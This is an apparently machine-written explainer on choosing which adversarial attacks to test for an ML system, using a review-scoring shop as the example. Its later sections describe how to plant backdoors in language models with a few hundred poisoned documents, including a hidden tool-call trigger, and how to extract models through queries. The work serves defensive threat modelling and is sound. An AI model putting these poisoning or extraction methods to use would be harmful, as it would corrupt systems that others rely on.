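# From risk profile to attack strategy: choosing which adversarial attacks to consider for a machine learning system

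## Risk profiles, threat models and the main attacks on machine learning

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. These attacks exploit the learning itself, so an attacker doesn't have to break into the system. A spammer can reword a message until a filter lets it pass, or feed the filter misleading examples to learn from. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. No owner can test a system against everything in that literature, so they have to choose which attacks to consider. A sensible place to start is a risk profile, which is a statement of what the owner fears.

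### Training and deployment

A predictive model passes through two stages. During training, a learning algorithm receives examples, usually with the right answer attached to each one (this email is spam, that one is not), and adjusts the model until its answers fit them. After deployment the model meets new inputs that carry no answer and has to supply one. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the training step as a minimisation:

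f* = argmin Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), over all f in F

Here each xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label, the correct answer. F is the family of functions that the algorithm can choose from, and the loss ℓ measures how far the answer f(xᵢ) is from yᵢ. An attacker who can change the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) can change which function the algorithm chooses, and one who can't may still choose the x that the trained function receives. Some owners retrain on data that arrives after deployment, so training and use overlap. Barreno and colleagues warn that an attacker can then shape the model gradually, which is hard to detect.

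Training also assumes that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. The usual accuracy test, which uses examples held back from training, makes the same assumption, and an attacker deliberately violates it. For example, a filter that catches nearly all of last year's spam may catch much less of the spam written to evade it. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) conclude in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that ordinary performance tests cannot replace a security evaluation.

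### Risk and the risk profile

In security, risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the severity of its outcome. Vassilev and colleagues use the definition from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, where risk measures how much a possible event threatens an entity and how bad the outcome would be. A system's owner can usually judge severity. Likelihood is harder to estimate because the owner can't calculate it from past failures, as an engineer can for a hard disk. An attack happens when someone wants to carry it out and has the access to do so, so any estimate of its likelihood depends on assumptions about people's motives and access.

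A risk profile has three parts. The system's owner states which harms matter and how much weight each one carries, which threat actor worries them (the person or group assumed to attack, such as a customer, an employee, a supplier or a state), and how exposed the system is to that actor.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for ranking attacks on a given system, collects very nearly this information with a questionnaire. The system's owners first answer factual questions about the model's task, data and architecture. They then rate conditions that would help an attacker, such as how easily the attacker can manipulate the model's inputs through a programming interface, on a scale from zero to one. They use the same scale to rate the severity of different outcomes: wrong outputs for particular inputs, exposure of training data or proprietary parts of the model, and a jump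 in the resources the model consumes. Each completed questionnaire covers a single threat actor, since an employee and a customer differ in what they can do, know and want. The person answering needs to know the system well but doesn't need training in adversarial machine learning.

People easily mistake three other things for a risk profile. One is the threat model, an explicit statement of an attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett et al., 2021) describes threat modelling as an engineering technique for working out security requirements, in which a team identifies threats, sets feasible objectives, finds the relevant weaknesses and designs defences. "We fear competitors who want to sink our ratings" can be an entry in a risk profile, but it is an incomplete threat model because it doesn't specify what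 the competitors can submit or see.

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation or a society will accept. Two firms could fear the same actor and the same harm equally, and still disagree about whether the remaining risk justifies another month of testing. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of tolerance because it depends too heavily on the application and its context. This is reasonable for a standards body, but it leaves system owners with terms for describing attacks and no rule for deciding when the remaining risk is acceptable.

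Lists of vulnerabilities or risks are a third source of confusion. In January 2020 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published an analysis that tied 78 specific risks to the components of a generic machine learning system. The reviewer in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* welcomed the work but found that it mixed different kinds of entries. Some looked like things an attacker could do (text encoding), others like things that could go wrong (storage), and others like the effects of something having gone wrong (legal trouble). Such a list is useful as a library, but it doesn't specify who owns the system or who might attack it, so it is the same for a shop and a hospital.

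### A shop that scores its reviews

Shapira and colleagues tried their method on six working systems. One is simple enough to follow through every step from a risk profile to a test. An online shop lets buyers review its sellers' products. A model scores each review for quality based on its content, usefulness and apparent relevance, and the shop displays the reviews from highest score to lowest. The order influences what people buy. The threat actor is someone who can submit reviews by posing as a legitimate buyer.

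The people who worked on the system told Shapira and colleagues that they worried most about manipulated scores, which could mislead buyers, hurt sellers and damage the platform's reputation. They were less concerned about delays and outages because they expected users or administrators to notice quickly and deal with them. They gave these views when the researchers asked them to approve a ranking of attacks that the method had already produced, so the views are weak evidence of what they would have said without seeing the ranking. The researchers also withheld the company's name, its questionnaire answers and the detailed characteristics of the system, so the harms and the threat actor are public but the exact weights and much of the exposure are not.

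### Goal, capability and knowledge

Researchers' current way of describing attackers grew out of work on spam filters and intrusion detectors. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three axes: influence, specificity and security violation. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the trained model without affecting training. Specificity ranges from attacks that target one or a few points to attacks that aim to cause any error. Security violation separates integrity attacks, in which the system mistakes an intrusion for normal traffic, from availability attacks, which cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system is effectively unusable. Later versions of the taxonomy added privacy violations. The 2006 version had no separate axis for the attacker's knowledge,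 although Barreno and colleagues discussed it at some length and assumed, as is standard in security, that the learning algorithm is common knowledge.

In a journal article first published in April 2014, Biggio and colleagues reorganized these categories into a description of the attacker. Security violation and specificity became the attacker's goal. Influence became part of the attacker's capability, along with the number of samples the attacker controls and the features the attacker can change. Knowledge became a separate category. Earlier authors had discussed it only qualitatively, application by application, whereas Biggio and colleagues specified whether the attacker knows each component of the classifier. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) applied the same description to deep neural networks. They also corrected the belief, common at the time, that the field had begun in 2014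 with attacks on image classifiers, pointing out that researchers had fooled linear spam filters ten years earlier.

Security tends to become an arms race in which each side reacts to the other. When filters began analysing the text of spam, spammers in 2005 put the text into images. When defenders extracted text from the images, spammers added visual noise. By describing an attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, a designer can anticipate the next attack and simulate it before deployment. Biggio and colleagues make this precise by assuming that the attacker is rational and optimises a function representing the goal, within limits set by capability and knowledge. The solution to this optimisation problem is the best attack.

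Much depends on that assumption, and it poorly fits the evidence from at least one deployed system. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passes inputs it is uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, the investigators found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive the model by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. The attackers may have been rational about their time, but a calculation that leaves out effort would not have predicted what they did.

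### The main attack classes

An attack class is a group of attacks that share a mechanism. The names below are the ones commonly used in the literature for attacks on predictive models.

Evasion means altering an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. Spammers misspell the words that a filter looks for and add words that occur in ordinary mail. Biggio and Roli recall that a few careful changes of this kind were enough to trick linear filters while keeping the message readable. People also try to evade face checks. The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 such attempts in the second half of 2020, some using masks and others using deepfakes or pictures of somebody else.

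In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model to make the model misbehave. Spam that contains long runs of words from legitimate mail can teach a filter to distrust those words, until it discards so much legitimate mail that people stop using it. Other poisoning attacks aim to cause a few chosen errors without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The real cases they report involve models that kept learning from what users sent them. In several campaigns around 2016, for example, attackers sent millions of emails in an attempt to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

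A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen pattern appears in the input. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Another team later used sunglasses and earrings as the pattern against face recognition. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since the pattern is rare in ordinary data.

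Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters, usually from its answers to queries. A firm might send a rival's paid prediction service a long series of inputs, record the answers and train its own model on them. The copy need not be exact to be useful. Attackers often extract a model so that they can prepare other attacks on the copy in private.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, an attacker who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, as described earlier, so one simple method is to guess that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold.

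Property inference reveals facts about the training set as a whole that its owner never meant to publish, such as the share of people in it with a sensitive attribute. Data reconstruction recovers the content of individual records. The US Census Bureau studied this danger on a large scale for its own published statistics, and the results led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. Differential privacy limits how much a release can reveal about any one person.

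An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make a model consume excessive time or energy. The answers may be correct, but they arrive late or cost too much to produce, and other users' requests in the same queue are delayed. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, calls these sponge attacks and reports that their number is rising.

Attacks on generative systems such as chatbots add further classes. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary intrusions, such as attacks on the platform that hosts a model, to the older taxonomies of computer security. Owners worry about both kinds of attack, because a shop with rigged reviews suffers the same damage whether the attacker deceived the model or stole an administrator's password.

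Papers also define some terms differently. Barreno and colleagues classify evasion as an exploratory attack because it leaves training untouched, whereas Appel reserves "exploratory" for attacks that extract information and classifies evasion as "exploitative". "Targeted" has at least three meanings, so an owner's request for protection against targeted attacks is ambiguous. Barreno and colleagues use the word for an attack on particular inputs. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an attack that steers the model towards a particular wrong answer, and Xiong and colleagues use it for an attack on a specific algorithm or architecture.

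### Harms on one side, attacks on the other

System owners think about harms, such as misled buyers, angry sellers or a leaked customer list, while the research literature is organised by attack. Many of the people who would have to connect the two are unfamiliar with the attacks. Appel cites interviews in which almost two thirds of machine learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers named. According to Appel, most research on attacks concerns evasion, whereas practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. Appel also says that researchers tend to study a model in isolation, while practitioners run larger systems that contain one.

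It helps to write down the feared outcome as a requirement. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* gives two examples for a content moderation system: nobody should be able to extract violent depictions from the training data, and hidden instructions in an image should never trick the model into deleting user accounts. Unlike "The platform must stay trustworthy", both requirements name an outcome to prevent and are specific enough to suggest how someone might try to cause it.

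Even a good requirement leaves out facts about the system that affect which attacks are possible. Suppose the shop's owner writes that no seller should be able to push fake praise to the top of the list. A false buyer could attempt this by evasion, rewording a review until it ranks well. This depends on how many reviews one account may post and whether the buyer can see where each one ranks. The buyer could also practise first on a copy of the scoring model, but would need to observe enough rankings to build one. Poisoning depends on where the training data come from, which the requirement doesn't state and the owner may never have considered a security matter. If the shop trained its model once, on reviews selected by its own staff, the false buyer has no way to alter the training data, but if it retrains every week on whatever buyers submit, each fake review also becomes a training example.

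## From a stated harm to an attacker's goal

The shop's owner wants to stop fake buyers from pushing fake praise to the top of the page. Testing for this requires restating it as an attacker goal, which is the property of the system that an attacker would have to break. The restatement is uncertain because several quite different attacks can cause the same outcome.

### Integrity, availability and privacy

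Vassilev and colleagues define each property by how an attacker violates it. In an integrity violation, the attacker deliberately interferes with a predictive system so that it performs badly at its intended task and gives the predictions the attacker wants. In an availability breakdown, the attacker deliberately keeps other users or processes from getting timely and reliable access to the system's services. A privacy compromise is the unintended leak of restricted or proprietary information, including details of the training data, the model's architecture and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). For generative systems, they add misuse as a fourth objective.

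A fake positive review at the top of the page is an integrity violation because the model gave it a wrong score, the one the fake buyer wanted.

A stolen model is harder to classify. In older security taxonomies, the theft would be a breach of confidentiality, which Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge is the more common term. They classify it under privacy because researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to use that word for secrets about both the model and the people in its training data. They add in a footnote that a leaked model may also harm individuals' privacy, for instance if it leads to identity theft.

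This choice can mislead an owner who reasons that the shop holds no sensitive personal data and so has no privacy problem. That owner would rule out model extraction along with membership inference. The two attacks also call for different defences. Differential privacy, for example, gives no guarantee against model extraction because it protects the data, not the model. It is safer to consider the risks to people's data and to the model separately.

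### Eleven questions about severity

Shapira and colleagues divide the three properties into eleven impacts, and the owner rates the severity of each from very low to very high. A language model rewords the general questions to suit the system. The table gives the review shop's version of each impact and the attacks the researchers link to it.

| Property | Impact | In the review shop | Linked attack |
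|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Wrong output for chosen inputs | A crafted review ranks at the top, or a helpful one disappears | Evasion |
| Integrity | Wrong output when a trigger appears | A keyword or symbol always distorts the score | Backdoor |
| Integrity | Wrong output for a chosen subset | Reviews on one topic, or by certain reviewers, always get wrong scores | Targeted poisoning |
| Privacy | Membership leak | The attacker learns that a given review was in the training data | Membership inference |
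| Privacy | Leak of general traits of the data | The attacker learns which writing styles the data favour | Property inference, data reconstruction |
| Privacy | Leak of the data themselves | The attacker obtains training reviews, some never meant for display | Data reconstruction |
| Privacy | Model replication | The attacker's copy predicts the score a review would get | Model extraction |
| Availability | More resources for all inputs | Scoring slows down across the platform | Untargeted poisoning |
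| Availability | More resources for chosen inputs | Certain reviews take unusually long to score | Energy-latency attack |
| Availability | More resources during training | Retraining takes longer or costs more | Untargeted poisoning |
| Availability | Wrong output for all inputs | Unhelpful or malicious reviews fill the top of the page | Untargeted poisoning |

These ratings are more informative than a single rating for each property. Most of a shop's reviews are public, so an attacker learns little by finding out that one of them was in the training data. The attacker would learn more if the review was one the shop chose not to display, and a single "medium" for privacy would hide this difference. Learning which writing styles the data favour does little harm to anyone's privacy, but it could help a false buyer write a review that ranks well.

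Priorities also varied between the systems that Shapira and colleagues assessed. Privacy attacks ranked unexpectedly high for a model that detects malware in email, and the researchers attributed this to regulatory requirements and the sensitivity of the messages. They published only final scores, which also depend on how easy each attack is, so the effect of the severity ratings alone is unknown.

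At least one link in the table looks too narrow. Following it, an owner who worries about a platform-wide slowdown, but not about individual slow reviews, would consider poisoning but no energy-latency attack. Yet slow reviews also delay the others in the queue, and an attacker can send them without access to the training data.

The questionnaire also leaves out the threat actor's motive. Of its 33 questions, 11 cover severity and the rest cover the system's design and what the threat actor can reach or know. Putting every review on a page in the wrong place would be a disaster for the shop, but it would be of little use to a false buyer, whose own reviews would be misplaced too. A rival platform might want that outcome. Severity ratings describe the owner's losses, so the owner still has to decide which of those losses the threat actor has a reason to cause.

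### One review or any review

Fake praise could come from a seller who wants one particular kettle review to rank first, or from a firm that sells favourable reviews in bulk and doesn't care which of them succeed. On Barreno and colleagues' specificity axis, the seller's attack is targeted and the firm's is indiscriminate.

The indiscriminate attacker has the easier task. If each fake review has an independent 2% chance of fooling the model, an attacker who gets one attempt with one particular review will fail 98% of the time. An attacker who submits a hundred and needs only one to get through will succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The owner requires that no seller push fake praise to the top, and any fake review that gets through violates that requirement, so the system has to withstand both attackers.

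Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning as an availability attack if it degrades a model on all inputs, and as an integrity attack if it affects a small set of inputs.

### Starting from assets

Severity questions cover only the harms that someone thought to put on the list. Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, start from the system's assets, such as its data and models, and work out how each one could fail. They adapted STRIDE, a threat modelling method from Microsoft that pairs six threats with the properties they violate:

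- spoofing (posing as someone else) violates authenticity
- tampering violates integrity
- repudiation (denying that something happened) violates non-repudiation
- information disclosure violates confidentiality
- denial of service violates availability
- elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have) violates authorisation

Once the analyst has decided which properties an asset must have, the threats follow from the list.

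Some of these assets would probably never come up in a conversation about misled buyers. One is validation data, the labelled examples that developers use to decide when to stop training. Mauri and Damiani warn that changing even one of these examples may be enough to raise the measured error and end training too soon. Attackers can also tamper with the test cases that developers hold back, so that measured accuracy differs greatly from accuracy in use.

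The method's one worked case is a European renewable energy company that predicts failures on the power grid. Sensors at power stations send readings to logger cards, which sign them and forward them to the company. The company adds labels and streams the training data to a separate machine learning platform. Training data must be authentic and intact, so the threats are spoofing and tampering. An attacker could tamper by injecting false readings or by flipping the labels on real ones. The analyst can rule out false readings because of the signatures, but not flipped labels, because the company adds the labels after the cards have signed the readings. The analyst could not have found this distinction in a table, because it depends on the order of steps in this particular system.

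"Integrity" also means something different in *STRIDE-AI*. Mauri and Damiani define it as the inability of unauthorised third parties to change or add to the information that a model uses or generates. If the shop lets anyone with an account post reviews, a false buyer who rewords a review until it ranks well has arguably changed nothing without permission, but Vassilev and colleagues would count this as an integrity violation. *STRIDE-AI* covers attackers who manipulate the inputs of a deployed model, but it puts them under raw data and doesn't list integrity among that asset's properties. An owner who uses both sources should note which definition applies wherever they write "integrity".

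### Putting numbers on assets

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) also begins with assets. An assessor gives each asset or task that depends on the model a value from 1 to 100, then rates from 0 to 5 how much each security control (a protective measure such as load balancing or robust training) contributes to each asset. Base weights, also from 0 to 5, describe how much each control contributes to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each control has one set of weights for preparing against failures and another for responding to them.

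For one asset and one property, a control's relative weight is:

W = (B × M) / Σ(B × M), with the sum over all controls

B is the control's base weight for the property and M is its contribution to the asset. The assessor scores how well the organisation has implemented each control, from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by W and adds up the results. This gives the asset's protection score, P. The organisation's total for the property is:

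Σ(P × V), with the sum over all assets

V is the asset's share of the total value. Breier and colleagues illustrate this with three controls and four assets worth 45, 10, 35 and 75. One control, which could be a load balancer, contributes only to availability. If the organisation fully implements that control and none of the others, the formulas give about 0.80 for preparing against availability failures, and zero for confidentiality and integrity.

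The framework's weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability belong to the controls and stay the same across organisations, so it doesn't convert the importance of assets into the importance of each property. Asset values enter only in the last step, with one value per asset, so a customer list that must stay secret and a price list that must stay correct would look the same if both were worth 75. Breier and colleagues leave the balance between the three properties to the organisation's security policy. They recommend finding out what motivates the attacker, but their formulas don't include motive either. Their framework can show that a valuable asset has weak protection, which is useful for planning a budget, but the user has to know already which property matters.

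The three methods also differ in how much work they require. The severity questions need eleven ratings from one person who knows the system. *STRIDE-AI* needs a security expert to break down the architecture, choose properties for every asset and then interview the developers. The 2020 framework needs a value for each asset, an implementation score for each control and a rating for every pairing of control and asset. Even its small example has twelve such pairings.

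There is little evidence on how well any of these methods identifies the right goals. The owners and experts who reviewed the work of Shapira and colleagues judged finished rankings of attacks. Mauri and Damiani described a single case, and Breier and colleagues used an invented case. For the shop, the severity questions seem the best place to start because each rating corresponds to a specific goal. A brief review of the assets would then catch harms that the questions miss.

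### When a harm fits several goals

"The model makes wrong decisions" describes evasion, targeted poisoning and backdoors equally well. In each case the owner sees a fake review at the top of the page, so they have little reason to rate the three impacts differently.

The choice of attacks to consider depends partly on whose reviews get the wrong score and whether the attacker can repeat the attack. Evasion affects the reviews that the attacker submits. Targeted poisoning can also lower the scores of honest reviews by other people, such as praise for a competitor's kettle. A backdoor works for anyone who knows the trigger, for as long as the model keeps responding to it. If all of these would be equally bad, the owner should keep considering all three attacks until the facts about access rule one out.

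Widespread error is also difficult to classify, in this case because it counts as a failure of both integrity and availability. Shapira and colleagues give "incorrect outputs for all inputs" a code that ends in I for integrity, but list it under availability. Mauri and Damiani define availability as producing useful outputs that are clearly distinguishable from random noise, so by their definition a model that answers instantly with nonsense is unavailable.

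One example from Vassilev and colleagues could be classed as an attack on either availability or integrity. Systems that detect attacks on industrial equipment often retrain on data from normal operation, because the equipment's signals drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later misses real attacks. Vassilev and colleagues discuss this under availability, but Barreno and colleagues count a missed attack as an integrity violation. The campaigns against Gmail's spam filter are similar, since their purpose was to get other malicious emails through.

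How the harm would be detected matters more to the owner. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning that degrades the whole model usually shows up in standard accuracy measurements because the drop is large, while targeted poisoning is notoriously difficult to defend against. The people who worked on the review system expected others to notice delays and outages quickly. Widespread misranking is less certain to be noticed quickly, even though it carries the same label. Every visitor can tell that a page is slow, but a badly ordered page looks much like any other, so someone has to be measuring accuracy to detect it.

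### Copying a model as an end or a means

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski et al., 2019) distinguishes two purposes of model extraction, theft and reconnaissance. A thief has an economic motive and wants a model that does the same job as the original. An attacker on reconnaissance studies the copy, with full knowledge of how it works, to prepare another attack such as evasion or membership inference.

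The two purposes require different copies. A thief needs accuracy, the share of inputs x for which the copy g gives the correct answer y. Reconnaissance needs fidelity, the share for which g agrees with the original model f:

accuracy = Pr[g(x) = y]

fidelity = Pr[g(x) = f(x)]

Suppose the shop's model overrates long reviews. A thief would be happy with a copy that lacks this flaw, but a false buyer needs a copy that has it, because the fake review will exploit it. Neither attacker needs the original weights, which no series of queries could identify, because many different networks give identical answers.

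Results on theft are therefore weak evidence about reconnaissance. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) studies attackers who have no realistic data and must invent their queries. It concentrates on theft, so it measures the copy's accuracy on the original model's test set. With the best earlier method, a copy of an image classifier was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% accurate after 8.8 million, and an attacker without real data couldn't have known when to stop. These figures don't measure how often the copy repeated the original's mistakes. These attackers also face a harder situation than the false buyer, who couldn't post millions of reviews but can collect the ones already on the site, note their order and train a rough copy on them.

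*Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains that an attacker who practises on a copy avoids sending the real model queries that its owner might detect. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers trained a stand-in for ProofPoint's email protection system and used what they learned to evade the real one. This shows that the approach can work on a commercial product, but not that criminals use it.

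The severity questions handle this poorly. Shapira and colleagues ask the shop's owner how bad it would be if an attacker copied the scoring model, and they don't link extraction to any other impact. An owner who doesn't fear theft could reasonably answer "very low", even though the researchers themselves mention that the copy could help to develop further attacks. They list evasion with a substitute model as a separate attack, which partly makes up for this. Even so, an owner who rates manipulated rankings as very severe should give a similar rating to a copy that helps someone manipulate them, regardless of the model's market value.

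## What the attacker can reach and change

An attacker's capability is what they can reach or change in a system. Whether the false buyer can copy the scoring model or corrupt its training data depends on it. An owner can check capability more directly than any other part of a threat model, by looking at account settings, contracts and data pipelines, but can only guess at what the attacker wants and knows.

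### Six kinds of capability

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six kinds of capability that an attacker of a predictive model might have. Each corresponds to a question that the people who run the system should be able to answer.

| Capability | Question for the owner | Attacks it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Control of training data | Can outsiders add or change examples that the model will learn from? | Poisoning, including backdoors |
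| Limit on labels | Who decides the right answer for those examples? | With the limit, only poisoning that leaves labels alone; without it, false labels too |
| Control of the model | Who can supply or alter the model's parameters? | Poisoning of the model itself, including backdoors |
| Control of source code | Whose code trains and runs the model? | Backdoors, lower accuracy on chosen classes |
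| Control of test data | Can outsiders choose or alter the inputs that the deployed model receives? | Evasion, use of a backdoor's trigger |
| Query access | Can outsiders send inputs and see the answers? | Black-box evasion, energy-latency attacks, model extraction, membership inference |

"Test data" here means the inputs that reach the model after deployment. Developers also use the term for the examples they hold back to measure accuracy.

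The limit on labels differs from the rest because it describes something the attacker can't do. An attacker without this limit can add a worthless review to the training data and mark it "excellent". Under the limit, the attacker can still add examples, but someone else labels them. This is often the case in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared threat intelligence service, and antivirus signatures or another outside process label it. In one incident, attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to one such service, VirusTotal, to make it misclassify the family. Backdoors are also possible under the limit, but they typically need more poisoned samples.

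In the shop example, whether the attacker can control the training labels depends on where they come from. If employees rate a sample of reviews for quality, the false buyer can supply reviews but not their labels. If the shop uses readers' "helpful" votes as labels instead, anyone with a few spare accounts can supply both.

Researchers have studied attackers' control of the model mostly in federated learning, where many devices or organisations train on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them. Any participant can send a malicious update. To degrade the combined model, an attacker usually has to control a large share of the participants, and most backdoors planted this way fade unless the attacker's participants keep taking part regularly. An owner who trains in one place still needs to know who supplied the model they started from, because the supplier could have altered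 it.

An attacker who controls the source code may not need to change the data. One published attack lowers accuracy on classes the attacker chooses by manipulating only the random numbers used in dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. A single product feature can provide both. If the shop retrains on whatever buyers submit, an attacker posing as a buyer can use the review form to plant a trigger in the training data and later submit a review that contains it. The form also gives query access if buyers can look up where a review landed. It therefore helps to list every capability that each product feature grants.

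### Reading, writing and physical access

"Access" can mean reading or writing. Someone who can read a model's parameters can calculate how to change an input to fool the model, while someone who can overwrite them can install a backdoor. Most of the six capabilities concern writing, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that what an attacker learns from reading the data, code or parameters can be crucial for stronger attacks. Anyone can read the shop's published reviews, but only people with buyers' accounts can add to them. A contractor with a read-only copy of the training set could leak it but couldn't poison it. An owner should therefore ask separately who can read the training data and who can change it.

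Attackers also differ in whether they can submit the input itself or only change what a sensor measures. An attacker who uploads an image file can set every pixel, but one who wants to fool a camera has to alter a physical object, and the alteration has to work at different distances and angles, in different lighting, and within the camera's own limits. Researchers have done this with printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and with black and white stickers on road signs.

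An attacker with physical access can also get round protections that work well against digital tampering. At the energy company Mauri and Damiani describe, logger cards sign the sensor readings, but someone who warmed a sensor would produce a false reading with a valid signature.

An attacker close to the hardware may not need the model's answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats side channels, such as a model's timing or power consumption, as a form of access separate from queries. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from electromagnetic signals. None of the six capabilities covers side channels, so an owner who ships a model inside a device that customers take home should add a question about them.

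### Scores and decisions

Two systems that accept the same number of queries can reveal very different amounts of information. Some return a score, such as "94% likely to be spam", and others return only a decision, such as "spam". Vassilev and colleagues use this difference to classify black-box evasion attacks, in which the attacker knows almost nothing about how the model works.

If the system returns scores, the attacker can make a small change to an input and see whether the score rises or falls. For a model s and an input x, the attacker changes the i-th feature by a small step h and calculates:

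(s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x)) / h

Here eᵢ is a change in feature i alone. The result estimates how strongly that feature affects the score, and with enough estimates the attacker knows which changes to make.

A decision gives less guidance because it usually stays the same after a small change. Some decision-based attacks therefore start from an input that already receives the desired answer. The attacker moves it step by step towards the input they want to submit and undoes any step that changes the decision. For example, a false buyer could take a review that ranks first and replace its phrases with fake praise one at a time, keeping only the replacements that leave it ranked first.

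The shop displays reviews in order of score. The buyer can tell from a review's position that its score lies between those of its neighbours. This is less informative than the score itself but more informative than "accepted" or "rejected".

Hiding scores makes the most difference for simple models. A logistic regression model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability y. An attacker who sees y can undo the conversion:

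log(y / (1 − y)) = θᵀx

The vector θ contains the unknown weights, including a constant term, and the attacker chooses the input x, so each query yields one linear equation in the weights. The attacker can solve for all the weights with one well-chosen query per weight. Zhao and colleagues say that exact recovery usually takes one to four queries per parameter. If the service returned only a decision, each query would reveal only whether θᵀx was above or below a threshold, and the attacker would have to narrow down the weights gradually.

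Hiding scores probably protects neural networks less. Nguyen and colleagues compared several extraction methods on an image classifier that was 95.55% accurate. An older method that received the model's probabilities produced a copy with 59.09% accuracy after 30 million queries. Their own method, which received only labels, reached 85.24% after 10 million. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of scores, but it shows that returning only labels won't reliably prevent copying. Some membership inference attacks also need only labels.

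### A share of the data or a number of samples

Yes-or-no answers about what an attacker can change are too coarse. For training data, the answer is yes whether outsiders write one in a hundred thousand of the reviews a shop trains on or all of them. The answer needs a quantity, and for poisoning it isn't obvious which quantity matters.

If the attacker adds n poisoned examples to N clean ones, the poisoned share is n / (n + N). Earlier studies of poisoning in large language model training assumed the attacker controls a fixed share. On that assumption, larger datasets are safer, because an attacker facing ten times as much clean data has to write ten times as much poison. But if success depends on n alone, adding clean data doesn't make the attack harder.

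Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began like an ordinary document, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. They trained 72 models in all, including repeats and some runs with half or double the usual text.

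The study measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no real difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. One earlier study assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

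The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success barely changed. However, they taught the models only simple behaviours and didn't test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the safety training that usually follows. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

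Later work supports the idea of a fixed count but finds different counts. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a language model with about 4 billion parameters, testing a backdoor that makes the model issue a hidden call to a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people train and share separately from the main model. The number seems to depend on the behaviour and the kind of training, so an owner shouldn't treat 250 as a universal threshold.

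Making a model worse at everything is a different matter, because clean data does dilute that kind of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with and without poisoned text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. They found that the damage approximately follows a power law:

Δ(ε) ≈ C·εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the data. To see such general damage, they used larger shares than the backdoor studies had. They also proved that under ordinary smoothness conditions a should be 2. Training on clean data ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A little poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance, so cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth.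 The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to heavy-tailed data, in which rare and extreme examples provide much of the signal.

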